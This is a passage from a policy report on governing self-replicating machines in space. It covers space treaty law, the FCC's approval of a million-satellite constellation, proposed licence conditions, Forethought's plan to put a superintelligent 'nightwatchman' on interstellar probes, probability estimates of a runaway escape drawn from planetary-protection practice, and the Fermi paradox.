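In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare asteroid mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch even though no state owns the water. Opponents reply that extracting resources is a way of appropriating a place by using it.

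The fishing comparison is less convincing if replicators consume the whole asteroid. Fishing boats leave the sea for others to use, but the replicators would leave only machines. Article I gives all states free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so another state could argue that using up the asteroid was unlawful even if taking each tonne was lawful on its own. The owner could answer that astronomers know of more than a million asteroids, and that the treaty doesn't limit how much of one a company may use.

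The size of the asteroid might also matter. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* points out that the Outer Space Treaty does not define "celestial bodies". Lawyers debate whether the term covers natural objects as small as specks of dust, and whether it covers constructed objects such as space stations. If a boulder in space is not a celestial body, a company could consume it with less legal risk. It is also unclear when an asteroid that replicators were gradually turning into machines would stop being a celestial body and become property.

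If the machines were out of control, Article II might not apply. No government would be claiming the asteroid, and it would be hard to argue that a government was using the asteroid through machines it could not command. The contamination rule would be little help, because machines made from the asteroid's own rock add almost nothing foreign to it. The Moon Agreement's ban on disrupting the environment would fit much better, but it binds only the states that have joined the agreement.

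### Copies leave the Solar System

The Outer Space Treaty sets no outer limit on where it applies, so a state's duties would not end when its machines left the Solar System. An object's location does not affect its ownership either, so the United States still owns the two Voyager probes, which have travelled beyond the region dominated by the solar wind. The Moon Agreement, by contrast, applies only within the Solar System.

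Supervision would soon become impossible in practice, because each message would take years to arrive. On the broad reading of "space object", the launching State would remain liable for copies built around other stars thousands of years later, when that State would probably no longer exist. On the narrow reading, those copies would have no launching State unless someone had launched them again.

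The Liability Convention lets states claim compensation for damage to themselves and their people. An alien civilisation could not use it, and human settlers could claim only through a state or organisation it covered. The duty to consult would also be weak, because no state has activities around another star that the machines could interfere with.

Law could therefore make a practical difference to interstellar replicators mainly before launch, when a government decides whether to authorise them and on what conditions.

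### How the United States authorised a million satellites

A regulator can interpret this task narrowly, as the largest recent authorisation shows. In November 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of up to one million satellites for AI computing. The satellites would not copy themselves, but SpaceX asked to operate far more machines in space than anyone had before.

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026. The FCC's notice inviting comments (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Such a civilisation would use the full power of its star, as the builders of a complete Dyson swarm would. SpaceX defended the plan in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) as a way to meet demand for AI computing.

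Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject Musk's plan for a million satellites. Crisolago reports in *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites* that Amazon estimated deployment would take more than 220 years. Amazon complained that every other operator in low Earth orbit would have to plan around a constellation that might never exist. This resembles an argument about due regard, though it came from a competitor and not a government.

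The order, DA 26-1273, appeared on 25 November. "DA" marks decisions that FCC staff make on delegated authority, without a vote by the commissioners. The order describes the result as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026).

Starmind's satellites would communicate mainly by laser. TechRadar explains that the licence covers backup radio links and the signals for tracking and commanding them. The licence does not give general permission to run data centres in orbit.

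In its order, the FCC also examined debris risks, including collisions, satellites that fail before disposal and casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX promised to check at lower altitudes that its satellites worked before raising them. The FCC accepted the debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometres. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX must submit a final plan in a new application before deploying any above that height.

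This condition could affect almost the entire constellation. A Russian-language report, *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), places 998,240 of the satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. If both reports are right, the FCC has accepted the debris plan for fewer than 2,000 of the million. But the Russian report describes a milder condition, under which SpaceX needs a new application only for satellites it does not intend to burn up in the atmosphere.

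SpaceX wanted the option of retiring some satellites into long-lived orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun. It submitted collision tests and said they showed that the solar panels would produce little debris. The FCC found the evidence insufficient and deferred the decision. A regulator can therefore withhold approval for part of a project until the company explains what will happen to its machines when they are retired.

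Supervision will continue after launch. SpaceX must report every six months on close approaches to other objects, how often its satellites changed course, how many stopped working and how many re-entered the atmosphere, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). In a separate reform in July, the FCC (2026) required satellite operators to share tracking data. Similar reports would be useful for replicators, but they would need to include the number of new copies. A population that doubled every year would grow by 41 per cent between six-monthly reports.

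The licence also sets deadlines of one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX could lose its authorisation if it misses them. The FCC sets deadlines so that companies cannot reserve frequencies they do not use. If the same rule applied to replicators, it would penalise an operator who paused copying to investigate a fault.

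The FCC did not consider the effects on the environment and astronomy. In its order, quoted by Crisolago, it decided to "dismiss comments and concerns raised regarding topics over which the Commission has no authority". The astronomers' society replied, in a statement quoted by Smith, that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reports that environmental groups objected to the lack of an environmental review. The FCC had voted about eight weeks earlier to exempt satellite licensing from such reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

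KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that the FCC still concluded that Starmind served the public interest. The agency counted American leadership in AI as a benefit but did not count atmospheric pollution as a harm. An agency that judged a lunar replicator the same way could count the industry it would create as a benefit and treat the danger of runaway copying as someone else's responsibility.

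The FCC could limit the number of radio transmitters a replicator's owner may operate, much as it capped Starmind at one million satellites. Copies beyond that number would violate the licence, and the FCC could fine the owner or withdraw its frequencies. Machines that communicated by laser or needed no instructions could keep multiplying without the frequencies.

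## Proposals for governing replicators in space

Regulators would need new rules to limit replication itself, and not just radio transmitters. The proposals range from extra conditions in a national licence to a superintelligent AI that polices every settled star. Most concern space activity in general, so their effect on replicators is partly guesswork.

### Conditions in a launch licence

Nobody has published a set of licence conditions for replicators. This report offers three as illustrations: a cap on closure, a limit on generations and regular reports on the population. They are based on existing licensing practice and safeguards that engineers have suggested. The US FAA could impose them during its payload review, though Congress might first have to give it the power. Some American lawyers argue that the treaty duty to supervise private space activities doesn't bind companies until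 Congress passes an implementing law.

A cap on closure would keep the machines dependent on imports. The regulator could check it from Earth, because every shipment of parts needs a launch licence:

most copies possible = imported parts landed / (*M* × (1 − *c*))

Suppose each replicator weighs 100 tonnes and the licence caps closure at 90 per cent, so at least 10 tonnes of every copy must be imported. A company that has landed 50 tonnes of parts can build at most five copies within the cap. If a satellite photographs eight, the machines are making parts that the company had promised to import, and the regulator can refuse the next shipment. The licence should also name the parts that must be imported, such as chips. Otherwise the company could meet the requirement by shipping 10 tonnes of steel beams for each copy, even if the machines could make the beams and everything else themselves.

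To limit generations, the regulator might allow ten rounds of copying in which every machine makes one copy, so that a single seed produces a population of at most 1,024. It would inspect the counters that enforce this limit before launch, but testing could not prove them safe enough. If a company builds *n* copies and sees no failure, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one in a million copies inherits a broken counter, it would have to build three million without a failure. The regulator would have to rely instead on analysing the design and on safeguards that fail for different reasons.

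Reports on the population must also leave time to act:

alarm level = permitted number / 2^(response time / doubling time)

If the licence permits 1,000 machines and a response takes three years, the regulator should start responding at 125 machines if the population doubles every year, or at about 660 if it doubles every five years. A company might under-report its machines, so the regulator would also need its own observations.

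These conditions would work best on an industrial replicator whose owner wants permission for further launches. They would not stop a government from releasing replicators deliberately, since it could approve its own launch. Licensing would not stop machines that left against their makers' wishes, but a closure cap would still leave them short of parts. A company that disliked the conditions could move to a country without them, which is the main reason for having international rules as well.

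### A standing conference for the Outer Space Treaty

Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, proposes giving the Outer Space Treaty a Conference of the Parties (COP), a regular meeting of its member states like the one the climate treaty has. Under international law, later agreements between a treaty's parties about its meaning help determine how it is interpreted. A COP can therefore define a vague term without amending the treaty or requiring governments to ratify the definition. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate COP may count as such agreements.

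Sandler thinks the other routes have stalled. A new treaty or an amendment would need more than 110 states with conflicting aims to agree on one comprehensive deal. The United Nations space committee can agree on guidelines, but they are voluntary. Officials from several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the advantages and disadvantages before deciding whether to comply with the committee's 2019 guidelines. Governments could solve this by giving the committee the powers of a conference of the parties (COP).

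As Sandler suggests, a conference of the parties (COP) could define "continuing supervision" for autonomous spacecraft and for the use of local materials. States could then agree that supervising a replicator means counting its copies. The COP could also add machines made in space to the standard reporting forms that Sandler proposes, and decide whether a copy built on the Moon is a space object. Later it could take up harder questions, such as which new technologies count as weapons of mass destruction.

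The states would decide by consensus, so a government with its own replicator programme could block any definition that threatened it. Other states would find breaches mainly by comparing that government's reports with their own telescope observations. The treaty also lets states visit one another's equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies, if they give notice and allow visits in return. Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that nobody has yet tested this right. If a visit confirmed a breach, an injured state would have a stronger claim for compensation, but the COP could not shut the machines down. The COP would mainly help with industrial replicators, by making it harder for a company to escape supervision by changing countries.

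Li proposes a narrower reform, updating the Liability Convention for spacecraft that use AI to make their own decisions. Clearer liability rules would give owners a financial reason to be careful. But owners would pay only after the damage was done, and no company could pay for the loss of the asteroid belt.

### Regulating the risk in advance

Proponents of the new field of interplanetary risk regulation also worry about relying on penalties. A penalty deters nobody if the disaster would also destroy the courts, and people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends civilisation. The proponents want institutions to estimate beforehand how likely and how severe each risk is, check whether a remedy would create other risks, and revise the rules as evidence comes in.

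Asteroid deflection is one of their main examples, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They suggest an international body to review missions that move asteroids and regulate who may make, sell or use the technology. A similar body could review replicator designs before launch and control the sale of seeds. It might detect breaches through surveillance, perhaps using AI, and leave enforcement on distant worlds to local courts.

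Such a body could catch an unsafe industrial design early. It might also make deliberate release harder, because an attacker would have trouble buying a seed. However, its powers against a government that refused to cooperate are undecided. It might also approve some replicators, because it would have to consider the benefits of space activity, including settlements that might survive a catastrophe on Earth.

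*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a new space treaty could limit launches into orbit, or the use of resources within or beyond the Solar System. These limits could be temporary, or could take effect only if a specified event occurred.

States might agree that nobody may use more than a thousandth of the asteroid belt until they have decided how to share the rest. A population that doubled every year would reach that limit about ten years before it consumed the whole belt, and one that doubled every five years would reach it about 50 years before. Astronomers could probably detect mining on that scale from its heat, but the treaty would still have to specify how states would respond. The limit might restrain a government or company that wanted resources, but it would not deter someone who wanted destruction or stop machines that nobody controlled.

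### Rules over interstellar distances

Haqq-Misra offers criteria for comparing systems of interstellar government rather than proposing a single system. He asks whether a proposal fits the Outer Space Treaty, whether history suggests states would accept it, and whether it is physically and politically possible over the long term.

Haqq-Misra's reading of history suggests that a world agency to license replicators would be hard to establish. He expects the major space powers to resist any new authority over them, reject compulsory sharing of resources, and stay out of new treaties. The United States, for example, has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because the convention gave an international authority control over seabed mining. Haqq-Misra calls these expectations a working hypothesis and accepts that they could prove wrong.

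Universe Today's *The Outer Space Treaty was Signed in 1967* describes the view that new space law will come from industry practice, contracts, national legislation and lawsuits. The launching government would then set the rules for an interstellar replicator and check its design before departure. After launch, the government could not send an inspector, and the distance would leave it little it could do about a suspected breach. Haqq-Misra expects states to become more likely to ignore the Outer Space Treaty under these conditions, and expects interstellar missions to need some freedom to make their own decisions.

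He also discusses a proposal to keep parts of Mars as wilderness, and extends it to whole planets and star systems. A government could apply this to replicators by putting a list of forbidden places in their instructions. The list might protect those places from a well-made industrial replicator, but a copying error could remove it, and someone planning a deliberate release would leave it out.

### Waiting before leaving the Solar System

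Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that people must take responsibility for what such probes do. They would have few ways to do this after launch, which is a good reason to postpone interstellar missions until people have settled how to govern them. *The most important thing we'll ever do* adds a moral reason to wait. Nearly every past society made serious moral errors, such as keeping slaves, and settlers might spread today's errors across space with no way to undo them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes large-scale expansion into space altogether.

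A ban on fast interstellar launches would be fairly easy to monitor. A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in about six hours, so governments would probably notice the equipment needed to launch it. Slower probes would be easier to hide, but they could be intercepted more easily after launch.

Getting every capable state to agree would be much harder. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that delay might need a multilateral agreement that is not feasible. A single successful launch would defeat the ban, unless someone intercepted the probe. Even a perfect ban would leave the Solar System open to runaway industrial replicators.

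A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested expanding in steps. People would increase their resources tenfold, study what happened, and repeat this several times before leaving the Solar System. They would then know more about which failures to guard against. Regulators could apply the same approach to replicators by permitting ten machines, then 100, then 1,000. Each step is only 3.3 doublings, so the machines would have to stop copying during each review.

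### A nightwatchman on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, contains the most developed plan for governing replicators outside the Solar System. Under the plan, each departing probe would carry a superintelligent AI that would enforce contracts, protect property and defend people from attack at its destination, and do nothing else. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government limited to the same tasks.

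The enforcer has to be local because help from elsewhere would come too late. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would have little reason to fight a distant war. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's finding that empires on Earth have held together with message delays of up to about three months, whereas a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

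Forethought thinks enforcers would be necessary even if space were defence-dominant, because some harms do not require conquering anyone. Settlers might burn whole stars' worth of energy racing one another to new territory, cause suffering on an enormous scale inside their own borders, or trigger a disaster that no defence could stop, such as vacuum decay. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

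A small risk at each star adds up. If each settlement independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing great suffering, ten million settlements would produce about ten cases. The risk of vacuum decay does not add up in the same way, because if physics rules it out, no number of settlements will cause it.

Before the first dangerous probe left, people would agree on a narrow code that banned seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. The nightwatchman would remain powerful enough to defeat anyone else in the colony. It would watch large industrial sites, audit computer use, and ensure that no new superintelligent AI could interfere with it. Colonists could launch probes to other stars only if each one carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed limits on wasteful racing. Otherwise they would govern themselves. They could also ask the nightwatchman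 to enforce contracts with people at other stars, and it might collect taxes for shared projects.

Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after voting to ban something new or discovering another way to destroy the universe. Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. Nightwatchmen at a star 1,000 light-years away would follow the old code for at least 1,000 years after the vote, and the expansion of the universe would eventually put the most distant settlements out of reach. Forethought hopes few safety updates would be needed, because scientists should understand the main dangers before anyone leaves. Updates would also have the same weakness as instructions broadcast to replicators, because a forged update could change every nightwatchman that received it.

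If the plan worked, it would stop replicators from spreading unchecked between stars, whether they began as a company's mining machines, a weapon or an escape. It would not stop them from overrunning the Solar System. Forethought does not explain who would stop the first unaccompanied probe from leaving. Slow probes and probes that cannot replicate could leave without a nightwatchman, but nobody knows exactly which probes would be dangerous. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up, or the colony might be too strong for it by the time it arrived.

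Forethought took the idea of nightwatchmen from a space governance supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The supplement mentions nightwatchmen only briefly, as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought adds the other prohibitions and most of the detail. It also credits earlier thinkers, including Avi Parrack, who described a powerful but verifiably restrained enforcement system in a forum comment, and people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford.

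Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures, across all civilisations and all future time, to be far below one. With 100 billion settled stars, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 100 billion. Forethought admits that nobody can achieve perfect reliability today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software could eventually provide it.

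These methods might keep the copies identical, but the copies would then share any mistake in the design. Forethought acknowledges that one bug could endanger every colony, because the faulty nightwatchmen would be stronger than the people they guarded. Using several designs would make a universal failure less likely but would increase the chance that at least one design was bad, and one failure would be enough to allow vacuum decay. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs was flawed would be nearly 10 per cent.

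Forethought also worries about locking in a bad code. A broad code that was hard to change could prevent moral progress indefinitely, while a narrow one might leave loopholes. If the code were easy to change, the wrong people could take control of it. The surveillance would also conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. To limit this, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but they would then no longer prevent suffering.

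Governments could misuse such surveillance to find political dissidents, and Forethought would not trust any present government with it. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can give that guarantee now, so the plan is mainly an argument for delaying interstellar probes.

### When to make the rules

One objection to making rules early is that nobody knows what a successful replicator will look like. Lawmakers today would probably try to control computer chips, but Ellery's proposed replicator would use vacuum tubes. A general law should therefore apply to any machine that can copy itself, and leave the list of controlled parts to each licence.

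Early rules could also sacrifice benefits to prevent a danger that nobody has measured. For example, a company limited to 90 per cent closure would have to ship 100 times as much from Earth as one at 99.9 per cent to build the same amount of industry. The extra shipping could make some projects unaffordable, including ones that would never have become dangerous.

Weak enforcement makes the burden of these rules harder to justify. As Haqq-Misra notes, a state can follow a treaty, leave it or ignore it. One major space company already says in its terms of service that no government on Earth has authority over activities on Mars. If only careful developers obeyed the rules, careless ones might reach full closure first.

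Rules can also protect whoever is already ahead. SpaceX could afford a long licensing process more easily than a start-up. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario's property rights would permanently extend the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into space, with some people buying up others' galaxies. A nightwatchman that protected those rights would make them very hard to change. But having no rules could also entrench the leader. *How to make the future better* warns that a country could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the Solar System.

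The best argument for starting early is that states may agree more easily before they know who would lose. 80,000 Hours suggests this could apply to matters that are not yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the Solar System. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that a clause on off-world resources might meet little opposition, because they get little attention in space law. It reported in 2025 that people were discussing a major new space treaty within a couple of years. Haqq-Misra and Sandler give good reasons to doubt that such a treaty would succeed, but a COP could discuss the same questions.

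Conditional rules would avoid some of the cost of acting early. For example, states could agree now that closure caps and inspections would begin once anyone demonstrated Phase C of the NASA programme, in which machines make all their own parts from metal stock supplied by people. Companies would pay almost nothing until then, and regulators would still have some time before the machines could start from raw rock. A developer might hide the demonstration or dispute whether it counted, so the agreement would need a precise test, and inspectors would need access to laboratories on Earth.

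## How the probability of an escape could be estimated

A regulator needs some idea of how likely an escape is before it decides how strict to be with replicators. There are no past cases to estimate this from, so the usual approach is to break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Space agencies have tried this with microbes, which can also multiply after landing on another world.

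### Turning the premises into a chain

The six premises form a chain if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

The table applies this to an industrial replicator built by 2100 and lists the premises in the order the events would happen. Both sets of numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Step, if all the earlier ones happen | Sceptic | Worrier | Worrier's figure ÷ sceptic's |
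|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a replicator that can make all its own parts in space | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Someone launches it | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| The limits on its numbers fail, or it has none | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Nobody stops the growth while there are still few machines | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| The population outgrows every later attempt to destroy it | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| **Mass escape** (first five steps) | 0.027% | 9.6% | about 350 |
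| Humanity permanently loses most of its potential | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| **Existential loss** (all six steps) | 0.0027% | 3.8% | about 1,400 |

The sceptic and the worrier differ by at most a factor of eight on any one step, but by a factor of about 1,400 on the final result. They disagree most about whether the limits on replication would fail and whether full closure is possible, so research on those two questions would do most to narrow the gap between their estimates. Research on launches would hardly help, because both expect the owner to pay for one. For machines that leave against their makers' wishes, the launch might be the least likely step.

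### Linked steps

The chain gives the wrong answer if someone estimates the probability of each step without taking the earlier steps into account. Suppose 10 per cent of builders are careless. Their limits fail 80 per cent of the time, and nobody steps in 90 per cent of the time. For careful builders, the limits fail 2 per cent of the time, and nobody steps in 10 per cent of the time.

Across all builders, the limits fail in 9.8 per cent of cases, and nobody intervenes in 18 per cent. The chance that both happen is 7.4 per cent. Multiplying the two averages would give only 1.8 per cent, about a quarter of the correct figure, because it ignores that both failures mostly happen to the same careless builders. Once the limits have failed, the builder is probably careless, and the chance that nobody intervenes rises from 18 to 75 per cent.

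The steps in an escape can also affect each other in ways that make it less likely. Fast-growing machines would be harder to destroy, but they would give off more heat, and people might notice them sooner. Treating growth rate and detection as unrelated could therefore lead to an overestimate of the risk.

### Too many steps, or too few routes

A long list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. A sceptic might divide "someone builds a replicator" into ten tasks, such as mining, refining and chipmaking, and give each a seemingly generous 80 per cent chance of success. The product is only 11 per cent. Dividing the same work into 20 tasks, each still at 80 per cent, would lower it to about 1 per cent, although the machine would be no harder to build.

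The probability of completing the tenth task should be estimated on the assumption that the engineers have completed the first nine and learned from them. A team that had solved nine hard problems would probably have the money and skill to solve another. If the first task had an 80 per cent chance of success and each later one 98 per cent, the chance of completing all ten would be 67 per cent. Engineers can also avoid a task, as Ellery hopes to do by using vacuum tubes instead of chips.

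The opposite mistake is to follow one route and forget the others. An industrial accident, a deliberate release and an escape against the makers' wishes all need a working replicator, but after that any one of them is enough:

*P* = *p*₁ × [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

Here *p*₁ is the chance that someone builds the replicator, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances of the three kinds of escape once it exists. If *p*₁ is 30 per cent and *a*, *b* and *c* are 10, 5 and 1 per cent, the chance of an escape is 4.6 per cent. Considering only the industrial accident would give 3 per cent. The formula treats the three routes as independent once the replicator exists, which is doubtful, since a design leaked from a careless company could also help an attacker.

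### What happened when space agencies tried this with microbes

A single microbe that survives the journey to another world and grows there could contaminate the whole place, so planetary protection has to deal with very small chances of very large growth. In 1965 Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published a formula for the probability of contamination:

*P*c = *N*₀ × *R* × *P*S × *P*I × *P*R × *P*g

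*N*₀ is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and *R* is the fraction that remains afterwards. The other terms are the chances that a microbe survives the flight (*P*S), that the spacecraft hits the surface (*P*I), that the microbe gets out (*P*R) and that it grows (*P*g). The formula works only when the result is much smaller than 1.

The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* describes a standard based on the Viking landers, which NASA launched to Mars in the 1970s. The standard starts with 300,000 bacterial spores and uses heat to reduce them to about 30. If a tenth of those survive the flight, the lander is certain to reach the surface, and a tenth of the survivors get out, the probability of contamination is 0.3 × *P*g.

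The result now depends on *P*g, which had little scientific basis. In 1978 an American expert committee put it at 10^-7 for the Martian polar caps and below 10^-10 for the rest of the surface. The National Academies note that these values were "arrived at subjectively", and that estimates had varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude since 1964. An increase that large would raise a risk of 3 in 100 billion to 30 per cent.

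COSPAR nevertheless used such probabilities to set limits. In 1969 it allowed a total risk of one in 1,000 for each planet over the period in which scientists expected to search it for life, and spacefaring nations received shares of that risk. Sagan and Coleman had imagined 60 landers and 30 other missions to Mars. If those 90 missions had shared the total equally, the limit for each would have been about one in 90,000. A limit on replicators would also have to cover the whole programme, because a risk that is acceptable for one launch may be too high when repeated over a thousand.

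For Mars and most other targets, COSPAR replaced this approach in 1984 with the mission categories it still uses. Mars landers that do not look for life may carry at most 300 spores per square metre of surface and 300,000 in total. Engineers can check whether a lander meets these limits far more easily than they can estimate the chance of growth on Mars, though the choice of limits still depends on an unstated judgement about that chance.

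### One in 10,000 for the icy moons

The probability method lasted longer for the icy moons of the outer Solar System, some of which have oceans under the ice. COSPAR required each mission to keep the chance of delivering even one microbe able to grow there below one in 10,000. If the calculated risk was higher, planners had to add safeguards or change the mission, according to the National Academies.

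A report in 2000 showed how to estimate the probability that a spacecraft would contaminate Jupiter's moon Europa. It multiplied the number of living cells on the spacecraft by seven factors, including the chances of surviving the cruise, surviving the radiation near Jupiter, and landing where the surface exchanges material with the ocean. The example gave a probability of 3.8 in 100,000, which was below the limit.

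In 2012 a committee of the National Academies rejected the method because it thought nobody could estimate most of the factors even to within orders of magnitude, with the possible exception of the chance of landing in an active area. Even the starting number of organisms was doubtful, for example, because laboratory cultures reveal fewer than 1 per cent of the kinds of single-celled organisms in nature.

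Several factors also overlapped, so multiplying them counted the same deaths twice. If radiation kills all but the hardiest 0.1 per cent of microbes during the cruise, and those microbes then survive the radiation near Europa, the true survival rate is one in 1,000. Multiplying a rate of one in 1,000 for each stage gives one in a million, which makes the spacecraft look a thousand times safer than it is.

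Treating microbes as independent can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose 1,000 survive and 1 per cent of Europa's surface connects with the ocean. If each microbe had its own 1 per cent chance of landing there, at least one would almost certainly do so. But they all travel on the same spacecraft, so the chance that any land there is 1 per cent.

The chance of a fault among replicators depends on whether the faults are independent or shared. If each of 1.6 million machines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a faulty counter, the chance of at least one fault would be about 80 per cent. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw in their shared design, making more copies would not increase that chance, but if there was a flaw, every machine would have it.

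The committee wanted planners to stop multiplying such factors unless data clearly established each value, its variation and its independence from the others. It proposed instead seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the destination could support life from Earth. A yes to any of the first six would free the mission from strict precautions. If only the seventh answer were yes, sealed parts would need moderate heating. If all seven answers were no, the mission would have to be strictly sterilised or even cancelled. *New COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (Doran, 2024) proposed a further update to the rules for icy worlds.

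No step in the replicator chain meets the committee's standard for multiplying probabilities. Even the sceptic's estimate, a 0.027 per cent chance of a mass escape, is nearly three times the one-in-10,000 limit, although that limit applied to a single mission and the estimate covers every replicator built by 2100. The chain helps show where people disagree, but a regulator should not approve a launch because someone multiplied the steps and got a probability below a threshold.

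Yes-or-no questions would suit a licence better than an estimated probability. A regulator could ask whether every copy needs a part that only Earth can supply, and whether the operator could reach and disable every machine before the population doubled. It could then require stricter safeguards if both answers were no. Officials would still have to decide how much certainty to require before accepting a yes.

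### Tipler's argument from the missing probes

The one piece of large-scale evidence about replicators is that astronomers have found no alien ones. Tipler used this to argue that no other technological civilisation exists in the Galaxy. As Ellery presents it, his argument has five parts:

1. If other technological civilisations existed, some would have arisen long before ours.
2. At least one would have built self-replicating probes, because they are the cheapest way to explore.
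3. The probes would have had time to reach every star.
4. If they had reached the Solar System, people would have found some sign of them.
5. People have found none.

The third part has the most support, assuming the probes work. Stars in the region of the Galaxy most suitable for life are on average one to two billion years older than the Sun, and most estimates of how long probes would take to cross the Galaxy range from a million to a few hundred million years. Ellery calculates that if every probe made two copies per generation, 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes, more than one for every star.

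Wiley puts numbers on the argument by estimating how many probes should be in the Solar System now:

probes here = *N* × *f* × *n* × *G*

*N* is the number of societies that have ever lived around the Galaxy's stars, counting colonies separately. *f* is the fraction that send self-replicating probes, *n* is the number of missions each one sends, and *G* is the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches. Wiley's lowest values are 100,000 societies, a tenth of which each send one mission that reaches 1 per cent of the Galaxy. These values give 100 probes, and his highest values give 100 billion.

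These inputs are as uncertain as those for Europa. Wiley assumes at least 100,000 societies, but the true number could be one. The societies are also not independent, because *f* is zero for all of them if physics or engineering rules out such probes. The calculation shows that at least one of its assumptions is badly wrong, but not which one.

### Why nobody has seen any probes

Ellery favours the explanation that nobody else is out there, and suggests that complex life rarely evolves. If he is right, the absence of alien probes is no evidence about the danger of replicators, because nobody else has built any.

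One objection is that self-replicating probes are infeasible. Wiley replies that life already copies itself, and Ellery that people are already printing some of the parts. Neither reply addresses Marinko's objection about ageing on the journey, but that objection would not rule out a factory on the Moon.

**Builders refrain.** Sagan and Newman thought the danger of mutation would put wise civilisations off building replicators. That would be encouraging for anyone trying to govern replicators, but Ellery objects that the explanation has to hold for every civilisation at all times, which is hard to believe. If each of 1,000 civilisations had an independent 99 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 23,000.

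**Travel between stars is limited.** In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, each new colony has about five neighbouring stars within reach and a one-in-three chance of founding other colonies. Expansion eventually stops when colonies that do not found others surround those that do. Wiley found that if colonies could die out or change whether they founded others, gaps opened in this barrier and expansion could fill the whole simulated region.

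Wiley's "bandwidth" argument makes the absence of aliens harder to explain, although it is sometimes listed among the explanations. Other writers had suggested that overpopulation and war would spread from star to star until a whole civilisation collapsed. Wiley replied that starships could carry too few people for this to happen. He considers a large fusion-powered ship that takes 200 colonists every 20 years. Divided among four neighbouring stars, that is 50 people each, too few to overcrowd a planet. Each colony would therefore survive or fail largely on its own, so having more colonies would make it more likely that some lasted. A limit on moving people would not stop uncrewed probes.

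**People have not looked well enough.** *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that searches of Earth and the Moon have ruled out visible artefacts about ten metres across, but not buried ones. A lunar orbiter has photographed the Moon's surface at a resolution of half a metre. Impacts could have destroyed or buried an old base within tens of millions of years. Mining on asteroids might be harder to recognise, because the clays and other minerals it would leave behind also form naturally, and efficient replicators would recycle their scrap and broken machines.

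The paper proposes a more specific test, which is to look on the Moon for the unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium that fuel would have left if visitors had run thorium reactors there. Scientists found a natural reactor in Gabon through a similar anomaly in its uranium, 1.8 billion years after it had operated. Nobody has yet made the sensitive measurements on the Moon that the test needs.

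This reading works for a few quiet explorers but not for runaway replicators in the Solar System, because they would have consumed most of the asteroid belt, which is still there.

### What the missing probes say about our own risk

The evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody knows how many civilisations have built replicators or how often replicators get out of control. Suppose it is equally likely that 1,000 earlier civilisations built them and that none did. Suppose also that there is an even chance that each builder has a 1 per cent risk of starting a runaway that reaches the Solar System, and an even chance that the risk is practically zero.

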